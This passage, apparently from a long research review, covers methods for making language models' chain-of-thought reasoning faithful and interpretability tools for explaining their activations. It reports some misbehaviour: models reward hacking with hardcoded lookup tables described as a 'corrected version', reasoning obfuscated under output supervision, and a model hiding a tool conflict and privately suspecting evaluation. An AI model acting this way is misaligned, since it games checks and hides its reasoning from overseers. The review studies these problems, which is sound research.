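| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| Reward for naming cues | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |

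The matching reward raised both dependence scores, so the speaker was probably not just giving its answer early. These gains are much smaller than CSR's, but they are better evidence in one respect, because the training never corrupted reasoning or rewarded a changed answer. However, Sivakumaran and colleagues describe the early-answer score as based on accuracy, so a model might score higher simply because it gets more questions wrong. That could explain part of the matching reward's gain, but not REMUL's, because REMUL improved accuracy.

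Rewarding the model for naming cues instead made its answers depend less on the written reasoning. It produced by far the most disclosure but the lowest inserted-mistake score. A model can therefore get better at reporting what influenced its answer while relying less on its written reasoning.

The differences are modest and are reported without error margins. One of the four test sets has only 120 questions, so REMUL's 2-point gain in accuracy there amounts to two or three questions. Accuracy also depended on the choice of listeners. When Sivakumaran and colleagues replaced the three listeners with one chosen at random from the pool, accuracy fell below the untrained model's on both test sets they tried.

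### The trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy

In the REMUL experiments, rewarding matches alone lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and rewarding correct answers alone lowered all three measures of faithfulness. Training on the sum of the two rewards produced a model that was less accurate than the untrained one and no more faithful. During that training, the matching part of the reward rose slowly and the correctness part stagnated.

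Sivakumaran and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the two goals, which they say they weighted equally. But under their formulas, a speaker could earn up to nine points for matches and only three for a correct answer. The experiment shows only that this combination failed, and a different balance might have done better.

Training for the two goals separately recovered the accuracy and kept about 60% of the gain in naming cues and in the early-answer score. Some loss is understandable, because fine-tuning only the answer's tokens teaches the model to give the correct answer regardless of the reasoning above it, which works against making the answer depend on that reasoning.

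Some tension between the goals seems unavoidable, because mistakes in the reasoning can carry over to an answer that depends on it. Jessie has 12 dollars left, so the CSR model's answer of 28 is wrong. CSR reportedly lowers accuracy by less than one point, but that figure was measured with the model's own, uncorrupted reasoning. Dependence does harm when the reasoning contains a mistake that the model could otherwise have overruled. Basu and Chakraborty looked for this effect by showing 11 models their own reasoning followed by a wrong answer and asking whether they agreed. Models with more necessary steps agreed somewhat more often, but the correlation of 0.53 is not statistically significant with so few models.

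It is less clear whether reinforcement learning for correct answers generally weakens the answer's dependence on the written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty argue that it strengthens it, because o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained this way, had some of the most necessary reasoning steps. But they compared finished models that differ in many other ways. They also classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking this training partly because of how it behaved in their tests, which makes the argument somewhat circular. Experiments that train one model in several ways are more informative.

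Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, ran experiments of that kind on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. They use "faithfulness" more narrowly, to mean that the conclusion of the chain of thought matches the final answer, as judged by another model. As reinforcement learning for correct answers went on, accuracy rose but the reasoning matched the answer less often. When correct answers were rewarded only if the reasoning agreed with them, the reasoning and answers continued to match.

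Zhao and colleagues also wanted the model to resist misleading text. They added a caption or an opening line of reasoning to 40% of the training examples, and made it correct in half of those cases and wrong in the rest. Training on this altered data alone helped the model disregard false captions, but adding the reward for agreement made training unstable, and the model learned a shortcut instead. For example, one image of carrot sticks had a caption that called them celery sticks. The model trained on the altered data alone wrote its own description of the image and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with the combined reward copied the caption as its entire chain of thought and answered "celery sticks".

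That response fully satisfies the agreement requirement. Zhao and colleagues suspect that correct captions made the shortcut attractive, since copying one gives a correct answer and matching reasoning without effort. Copying should fail whenever the caption is wrong, so it would help only a model that can't reliably tell correct captions from wrong ones by looking at the image. This fits their view that the base model already lacked that ability. Rewarding agreement can't teach that ability, and here it seems to have kept the model from departing from a wrong caption.

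### Reasoning that never gets written down

Mayne, Kang and colleagues object to the whole approach in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They accept that explanations tend to be more faithful when the answer depends on them, but call this "useful, but unsustainable". They expect more of the reasoning to happen within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, as models improve. Written explanations would then play a causal role less often, so Mayne and colleagues would rather measure explanatory faithfulness.

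Basu and Chakraborty found that few reasoning steps were necessary in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which fits this prediction, although repetition in the text could also explain it. Other models still depend on written reasoning. Kimi-K2.5, for example, solved 96% of maths problems with it and about 2% when it had to answer directly. On tasks like these, a penalty would reinforce a dependence that already exists. But a capable model can solve the crayon problem without writing anything. Unless training completely blocks the direct route from prompt to answer, a penalty can create dependence on that problem only by teaching the model not to use an answer it could have reached without writing.

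## Can training stop the answer from bypassing the written reasoning?

A prompt can influence a model's answer through the chain of thought or directly. Nearly all current language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets the model use what it computed at every earlier token when it writes the next one. The model can therefore still draw directly on the prompt when it writes its answer after a chain of thought. In the circuit example, the metadata tag could have produced "open" by either route.

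Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call the direct route a shortcut and try to train models not to use it. They change how the model learns from the reward, without adding a penalty or changing the reward itself.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain of thought and $A$ for the answer. Jia and colleagues want a chain of thought to have three properties:

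- It is sufficient if it settles the answer. The entropy $H(A \mid C)$, which measures how uncertain the answer remains once the reasoning is known, should be low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds nothing further, so that $I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) \approx 0$.
- It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. Nobody can read this off a transcript, because it takes an experiment.

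A model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still use information from the prompt that the reasoning leaves out. Suppose the reasoning about the circuit rules out "magical" and "broken" but leaves both "closed" and "open" possible. Half the prompts that lead to this reasoning have a tag for "closed" and half have one for "open", and the model follows the tag 90% of the time. Then $H(A \mid C)$ is 0.693 nats and $H(A \mid P, C)$ is 0.325, so the prompt provides 0.368 nats of information about the answer beyond what the reasoning provides. Different reasoning would have left different options, but the model used the tag to choose between these two.

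A chain can also be sufficient without being necessary, as when a model writes "20 − 8 = 12" but would have answered 12 anyway. *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* found that models rely heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignore it for others. Finally, a chain can be complete without being sufficient, as when a model writes "this could go either way" and picks at random. Neither the prompt nor the reasoning helps predict a random pick.

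A chain that fully settles the answer is also complete, because $I(P; A \mid C)$ can never exceed $H(A \mid C)$ by the formula above. Jia and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call the two properties logically independent. In practice, a chain can still measure as settling the answer but not as complete, because they measure the two properties with different models.

### Measuring the two routes

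Sufficiency is measured as the entropy of a separate reference model's predictions about the answer after it reads the chain of thought. Using an outside model avoids circularity, but entropy captures only how certain that model is. If a chain argues convincingly for "closed" but the answer is "open" because of the tag, the reference model will be confident and wrong, and the chain will look sufficient.

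For the other two properties, they hide part of the text from the answer. Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt gives the distribution $p(A \mid C)$, and blocking attention from the answer to the reasoning gives $p(A \mid P)$. They compare each with the normal distribution:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \parallel p(A \mid C)\big) \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \parallel p(A \mid P)\big)$$

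A faithful model should have a low KL-DE (for "direct effect") and a high KL-Nec (for "necessity"). Both become hard to interpret when the model is almost certain of its answer, because the divergence is then roughly $-\log$ of the answer's probability under the mask. That is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 for 0.0001, although the answer has become very unlikely in both cases. In a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE depended heavily on the entropy of the answer, and that the direction of this dependence was inconsistent.

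They therefore rely mainly on gradients. For each token $t$, they compute $g_t$, the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it). Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total and Grad-Nec is the reasoning's share:

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t} \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

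If the gradients add up to 2 over the prompt, 5 over the reasoning and 1 over the answer, Grad-DE is 0.25 and Grad-Nec is 0.63. Because these are sums over tokens, both scores depend on the length of the reasoning. Reasoning twice as long with the same sensitivity per token would raise Grad-Nec to 0.77 and lower Grad-DE to 0.15, even though the answer's sensitivity to each word of the prompt hasn't changed.

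Jia and colleagues tested the measures on two models, using hard science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. They used four leading models to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's did in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher, and the difference was statistically significant.

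Two models provide only one ranking, which a useless measure would get right half the time. I'm also not convinced that KL-Nec was wrong.

The judges scored disclosure, while KL-Nec measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and one can increase without the other. When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded a model for naming cues, its answers came to depend less on its written reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found that models distilled from a stronger reasoning model rely heavily on their chains of thought for analytical and common-sense questions, while other models often use theirs to justify an answer already reached. The DeepSeek model is distilled, so KL-Nec may have been measuring a real dependence.

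### Four changes to the training update

Jia and colleagues change only the last step of GRPO, the update, which recomputes each token's probability and adjusts the parameters. The responses and their rewards stay the same.

The simplest change is an attention mask. Attention assigns a score $z_{ij}$ to how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, and the mask sets

$$z_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for every answer token } i \text{ and prompt token } j$$

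During the update, a mask hides the prompt while the model predicts the answer. The mask isn't applied when the model writes responses, so the direct route from prompt to answer was open when it produced the answers it is learning from, and will be open again in use. *HybridThinker* (2026), a paper on compressing long reasoning, also points out that a direct route gets no training signal if training always blocks it, but is still active in use. The paper's method therefore blocks the route for only a random selection of reasoning steps.

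A gradient mask avoids that mismatch. The model can still attend to the prompt when it computes its answer, but the mask blocks gradients from flowing back through the attention links from answer to prompt. The update therefore can't directly strengthen the shortcut, but the mask does nothing to weaken one the model already has.

The third method, CoT Gradient, restricts which tokens the parameters learn from. For a layer with inputs $X$, weights $W$ and bias $b$, it computes

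$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + \big(X \odot (1-m)\big)\,\text{sg}(W) + b$$

where $m$ is 1 at chain-of-thought tokens and 0 elsewhere, and $\text{sg}$ tells the trainer to treat $W$ as a constant. The output is the same as without the change, but only the reasoning tokens contribute to the adjustment of $W$. A wrong answer still influences learning, because the signal flows back from the answer to the reasoning it drew on. Attention from the answer to the prompt stays open. All tokens also share the same weights, so whatever the model learns at the reasoning tokens can change how it reads the prompt when it answers.

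The last method, FACT, makes the prompt less reliable. It adds a small disturbance to the prompt's internal representation, in the direction that raises the loss $L$ fastest:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$$

The model then learns from the disturbed version. This leaves both routes open, and it could in principle discourage the model from using either, because the reasoning draws on the same disturbed prompt.

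The two masks also need a lot of memory, because the amount grows with the square of the text's length. Jia and colleagues could not use them in their largest mathematics experiment.

### Results on arithmetic, code and mathematics

In the arithmetic experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Gemma3-1B, a very small model, on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, and its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number. All four changes made the number appear there much more often. Under ordinary training and most of the alternatives, overall accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score a model would get by always copying the professor. CoT Gradient did noticeably better than the others on problems where the guess was wrong.

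The mention rate is a lenient measure of disclosure because it counts any chain of thought that contains the guessed number. Most guesses are right, so a model that works out the correct answer in its reasoning will usually count as well. In a more convincing test, the researchers altered the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning, for example by doubling it, and compared how far each edit shifted the answer. Under ordinary training, the prompt increasingly dominated. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the reasoning mattered about as much as the prompt or more. FACT gave less consistent results.

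In the code experiment, Gemma3-4B received a faulty program and was rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. With every training method, the model soon passed nearly all of these tests but only about 32% of a hidden set, because it had learned to write lookup tables that return the expected output for each visible test. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the chain of thought almost never revealed the table. With CoT Gradient, the attention mask or FACT, it revealed the table substantially more often. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

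Disclosure here mostly means that the table's code appears in the reasoning. In one example, the prompt told the models not to hardcode the test inputs. The three models that disclosed the table drafted it in their reasoning and introduced it as "a corrected version" of the program. A programmer would recognize that this description was misleading, but would also see the table in the final answer. Disclosure would be more useful for a shortcut that the answer doesn't reveal.

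The mathematics experiment is the most interesting because its training data contained no hints. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO and with CoT Gradient, then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. As ordinary GRPO training went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgement held steady and implicit acknowledgement rose to about 90%.

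If "implicit" means that the hinted number appears in the reasoning, as it does in the arithmetic experiment, the 90% is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that follows a hint gives the hinted number as its answer, so any reasoning that arrives at the answer will contain it. The steady rate of explicit acknowledgement is better evidence. Models trained to name adverbs or teachers' opinions mostly failed to name other kinds of influence, whereas this model was never trained to name any. However, the result comes from only one model, and CoT Gradient mostly preserved an existing tendency to disclose influences rather than creating one.

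### Leaving the text ungraded

Rewards based on a simulator or on mentions of a cue depend on what the explanation says, so a model can earn them by learning to write what the grader looks for. In these experiments the reward depends only on the answer or the tests, and no grader reads the reasoning. Rewards that do depend on the reasoning text can make it less informative. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a coin-flip tracking task in which a length penalty drove the model to abbreviations that no longer showed what it was reasoning about. AtManRL, a method from Letitia Parcalabescu and her co-authors (2026), uses a reward that ignores the wording. It learns which reasoning tokens are crucial to a correct answer and rewards the model for reasoning that influences its answer in this way.

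*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that written reasoning can become less revealing even when training rewards only the output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning can make safe-looking answers more likely, so training reinforces both. GRPO reinforces every token of a successful response, including the reasoning, and CoT Gradient concentrates the learning on the reasoning tokens.

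### Influence that the reasoning carries but doesn't state

Even with the direct route completely blocked, the answer could still use information about the prompt that the written reasoning doesn't express. The answer draws on the reasoning's hidden states as well as its words. These are lists of numbers that the model computes at each word with access to the prompt, so they can hold information that the words leave out.

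Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *CASE*, which presents a method that blocks the direct route from question to answer during use. They fine-tune a model on examples where the question is misleading or missing but the answer still follows the reasoning. They then mask the question whenever the model answers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of science questions. "Dependence" is the share of answers that change when dots replace the whole chain of thought.

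| Method | Accuracy, easier set | Dependence, easier set | Accuracy, harder set | Dependence, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92.2% | 4.2% | 86.2% | 13.6% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 88.8% | 14.0% |
| Masking only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 86.8% | 62.4% |

Masking accounts for nearly all of the gain in dependence, almost inevitably, because once the question is masked and the reasoning is gone, the model has little left except the answer options. The accuracy figures are more informative, because they show that the model can answer well without looking back at the question. When Wang and colleagues deleted the question instead of masking it, so that no hidden states could carry it over, accuracy was still 93.8% and 85.6%, which means the visible text and the options were nearly enough to answer these questions.

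Their results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, were different. They kept the written reasoning fixed, swapped in another question and counted how often the trained model's answer changed. It changed 22.6% of the time with no masking and 65.0% with the question fully masked. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the model losing information it needs for a true-or-false decision. But two random guesses would differ only about half the time, so some information about the new question was probably still reaching the answer, most likely through hidden states. On the science questions, the same test changed fewer than 1% of the fully trained model's answers.

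Zaman and Srivastava found more direct signs of this by decoding models' internal activations into words. In chains of thought that never mentioned the professor, words such as "Stanford" or "professor" sometimes ranked among the top five decoded words. This often happened near the word "answer", after words such as "however", or at the start of a numbered step.

The written reasoning can also carry an influence without stating it. If the argument about unobstructed paths settles the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and editing the argument changes the answer, then the argument is sufficient, complete and necessary, but a reader still learns nothing about the tag. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a LessWrong post, describes informal attempts to have other models find the flaw in reasoning that a hint had biased. Smaller models consistently found no flaw, and leading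 models often agreed with the reasoning even though they could easily answer the same questions on their own. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell hinted from unhinted reasoning with 65% to 75% accuracy.

The choice of tasks may therefore have helped Jia and colleagues. Written reasoning can favour one of four options without including the reason, but it is hard for it to convey an exact number or eight test cases without spelling them out. Multiple-choice questions that include a professor's opinion would be a harder test of the training, but they used such hinted questions only to check their measures.

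## Can explanations be trained against a model's internal activations?

Researchers can sometimes decode a professor's influence from a model's hidden states even when the written reasoning never mentions the professor. This suggests training explanations to match the hidden states, instead of input attributions or changes in the answer. But a hidden state is a list of numbers and an explanation is a sentence, so training needs a way to judge whether a sentence fits the numbers.

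### Activations, features and patching

An activation is the hidden state that one layer computes at one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because the same one often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models represent far more concepts than an activation has entries, so the concepts have to share them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

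A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Its loss is

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ lists the strength of each feature, and $D$ turns those strengths back into an activation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most strengths to zero. A language model then reads passages where a feature is strong and writes a label for it. A feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might get the label "city names".

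Features describe what an activation contains, but the model may not use everything in it. Activation patching tests what the model uses. A researcher runs the model on one input and replaces an activation with the one from the same place in a run on another input. If the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "Italy" after receiving an activation from "Rome is the capital of", that activation carried information about the city. In the circuit example, copying activations from the run without the metadata tag into the run with it could show which activations carry the tag's influence.

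### Training an explainer on the output of these tools

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used such tools to produce training labels. They worked with a target model, whose parameters never change, and an explainer, often a copy of the target, which they fine-tuned to answer three kinds of question about it:

- What sort of text activates a given feature? The labels are descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public reference site for features. The explainer receives the feature's direction in its prompt, in the place of a word.
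- How does patching an activation change the output? The labels record what happened when the researchers ran the patch on factual sentences like the one about Paris.
- How does removing a hint change the answer? The labels come from asking exam questions with and without a line such as "Hint: The answer is B".

If $T(M, q)$ is the text that a tool produces for question $q$ about target $M$, the loss for the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ is

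$$-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}(T(M,q) \mid q)\big]$$

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss (cross-entropy), with the measurement written into the text to be predicted, as in CREDIT. Because the target model is frozen, its answers can't drift towards whatever is easy to explain, but its own explanations don't improve either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strict sense.

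The table shows how well different explainers described Llama-3.1-8B. For the judge score, GPT-4.1-mini compared each description with the Neuronpedia label. The prediction score is the correlation between how active the feature was at each word and how active another model predicted it would be after reading the description. The last column shows results from the same test on full activations, which none of the explainers had trained on. All scores are out of 100, with standard errors of at most 1.

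| Explainer | Judge score, new features | Prediction score, new features | Prediction score, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
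| Nearest neighbours | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

"Nearest neighbours" means reusing the label of the most similar feature in the training data. The trained Llama beat this method by 17.7 points on the judge score, so it had learned to do more than look up similar features. Qwen3-8B also did fairly well on new features, but on full activations it scored far below nearest neighbours.

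The untrained Llama did surprisingly well on full activations, scoring 43.3. Taking the best of five attempts per activation inflates that score, but training still added only about 6 points. The model seems to have had much of the ability to put a full activation into words before training.

Starting from a copy of the target also greatly reduced the labelling needed. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, under 1% of those available, the Llama explainer reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen3-8B.

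### Does a model have special access to itself?

Li and colleagues interpret these results as support for what they call the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that models trained to explain their own computations do so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. The comparison with Qwen3-8B fits this hypothesis, but two others do not. Llama-3-8B is a different model from the target, an earlier release with the same architecture, yet it came within a point of the target on every measure. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned sibling scored 57.1 on the judge's scale, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5.

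Explainers mostly perform better the more similar their activations are to the target's. By one measure, the similarity to Llama-3.1-8B is 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the instruction-tuned version and about zero for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B provides stronger evidence. Its activation vectors are longer than the target's, so it needs an added layer to convert the target's vectors into its own format. When the researchers first trained that layer to align the two models' activations, the score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8, although the larger model had gained no new access to the target.

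I read the feature results as evidence of compatibility, which is a weaker claim than "privileged access" suggests. The explainer receives the vector in its prompt, so it doesn't have to examine its own internals. It has to interpret numbers in a format it shares with the target, and a sibling model can do that just as well. Li and colleagues make much the same point about similarity, and their advice to start from a copy of the target holds under either reading.

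The hint task is better evidence for the hypothesis because the explainer sees only the question and the hint, not an activation. Qwen3-8B predicted exactly how its own answer would change in 83.4% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for Qwen's answer in 58.1%. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. Each model explained itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. Training was essential, since Qwen scored 8.9% before it and rarely predicted any change.

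Even here, the explainer may have no information about how the hint affected the target. A copy of Qwen can answer the question without the hint and will probably reach the target's answer, because it started with the same parameters. This gives it an advantage over Llama, but the advantage comes from repeating the target's behaviour rather than observing its reasoning.

The patching task raises a similar doubt. Qwen predicted the exact outcome of patches to itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. But a Qwen explainer that never saw the patched-in activation still scored 59.9%. So most of Qwen's accuracy came from the text and the location of the patch, and only about four points came from reading the activation.

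Other research on privileged access is mixed. Barez and colleagues say the most direct evidence for it is that models can sometimes detect when researchers inject a concept into their activations, even without training for it. But they also report that Song and colleagues (2026) found models no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Predicting it is a rather weak test of access to activations, because the software applies temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so a model can only infer it from the text it has already written.

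Two further negative results in the survey worry me more. Standard benchmarks for putting activations into words can be solved without any access to the target model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) also found that tools for reading activations gave AI agents no advantage over reading the transcript in predicting what a model would do under changed conditions. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

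### Are a model's own explanations better than another model's?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* looks for self-knowledge from the outside, in 18 leading models that nobody had trained for this purpose. The models made yes-or-no judgements on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar record, which differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

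$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

To test for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Models outside both families made the predictions.

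| Family explained | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage is small but consistent, and every confidence interval excludes zero. Roughly nine-tenths of the predictive value remained when a different model wrote the explanation, which means that most of what these explanations convey is what any capable model would write to defend the same answer.

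The remaining tenth could have several sources. One is the chain of thought, which most of these models can draw on, though the Gemma models don't write one and still had an advantage. A model's habits may also shape both its decisions and its explanations. A model that gives age a lot of weight may also tend to write about age, which would help a predictor even if the model had no access to the computation behind its answer. The comparison also left out models of the same family, so it can't show whether their explanations would have done just as well, as Llama-3-8B's did.

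Some explanations are very misleading even when average scores are good. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Across ten selected models, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

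### Errors in the labels

Li and colleagues needed correct descriptions of the features to train on, but no such descriptions exist. Labels from interpretability tools are estimates, so an explainer trained to reproduce them also learns their errors. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero. About 44% scored zero because the Neuronpedia label was poor, 11% because the judge was wrong, and 18% because the feature was active too rarely to characterise. Only about 27% were ordinary mistakes by the explainer. In one case of a poor label, the feature responds to phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described contrasts between ideas, but the label describes technical language about computing.

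The explainer trained on Neuronpedia labels had a prediction score of 45.1, higher than the labels' own score of 43.3. An explainer can outperform the labels it was trained on because their random errors partly cancel out over many examples. Li and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores may understate how good the explainer is.

That may be true of random errors, but consistent ones have the opposite effect. Suppose the labelling model described every contrast feature as technical language, perhaps because its sample passages came from manuals. The explainer would learn to do the same, and the judge would give it the top score. Inspecting low-scoring descriptions would therefore miss these errors. The prediction score is a partial check, but the model that makes the predictions was also trained on Neuronpedia labels.

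The labels for the hint and patching tasks are more reliable because they record what the target did. But each patch inserted one averaged vector into eight or nine layers at once, so a label of "unchanged" doesn't show that any particular layer was irrelevant to the answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) largely avoided labels in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly, according to *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The researchers instead checked whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

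The method uses two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs its estimate of the activation, $R(z)$. Training lowers the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns to predict the original activation by ordinary regression. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the reconstructor's error. The target model stays frozen.

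The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Their trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so before reinforcement learning the researchers fine-tuned both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. A KL penalty helped keep the later descriptions readable.

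### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The objective doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "dogs" for every baking recipe and "trains" for every poem. The reconstructor would learn this code because the two train together, and the reconstruction error could be as low as with accurate descriptions. In early runs without the initial fine-tuning, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

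Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information was not hidden in the exact wording. But this test would miss the code about dogs and trains, because none of these changes alters what a description is about.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests whether training for reconstruction favors true descriptions. Some autoencoders started from deliberately bad guesses, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. If reconstruction rewarded the truth, training should have corrected these guesses, but plausibility rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In autoencoders that started from normal guesses, it fell from 21% to 7.6%. These results suggest that the sensible content of the descriptions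 comes mainly from the initial summaries and that the reconstruction objective does little to preserve it, though it is uncertain whether this holds for larger models.

False details can also survive training because they barely affect reconstruction. In the Anthropic experiments, the verbalisers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check a single claim.

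These claims are all about the input text, so anyone can check them by reading it. The descriptions are most valuable for their claims about the model's thinking, and the error rate of those claims is unknown.

A description can also be accurate but omit the information that determined the answer. If the topic of a text accounted for 90% of the variance in some activations, and an unrelated metadata tag that determined the answer accounted for the other 10%, a verbaliser that always captured the topic and never mentioned the tag would still explain 0.9 of the variance, more than any of the autoencoders achieved. The squared error weights each piece of information by how much it changes the activation, regardless of its effect on the output. It also rewards the verbaliser for repeating the prompt, because the reconstructor is built from the target's own early layers and will compute similar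 activations from similar text. The descriptions sometimes quoted the prompt word for word.

### What the descriptions have been useful for

The descriptions have nevertheless led researchers to findings that other methods confirmed. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 to the user and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, which its reply also left out. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, also found the earlier answer and showed that it had outweighed the tool's result.

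Changing a model's behavior by editing a description of its activations is stronger evidence that the description is accurate than how convincing it sounds. In one example, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations at the end of a line about grabbing a carrot indicated that it was planning to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it with enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though this worked only about half the time.

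In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions contained evidence on more than 5% of transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced the suspicion. In the blackmail evaluation, suspicion appeared more in the model's own text than in the descriptions. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens per transcript, but even descriptions of tokens right beside a written suspicion did not mention it. Descriptions can therefore omit something the model is writing at the time.

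### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

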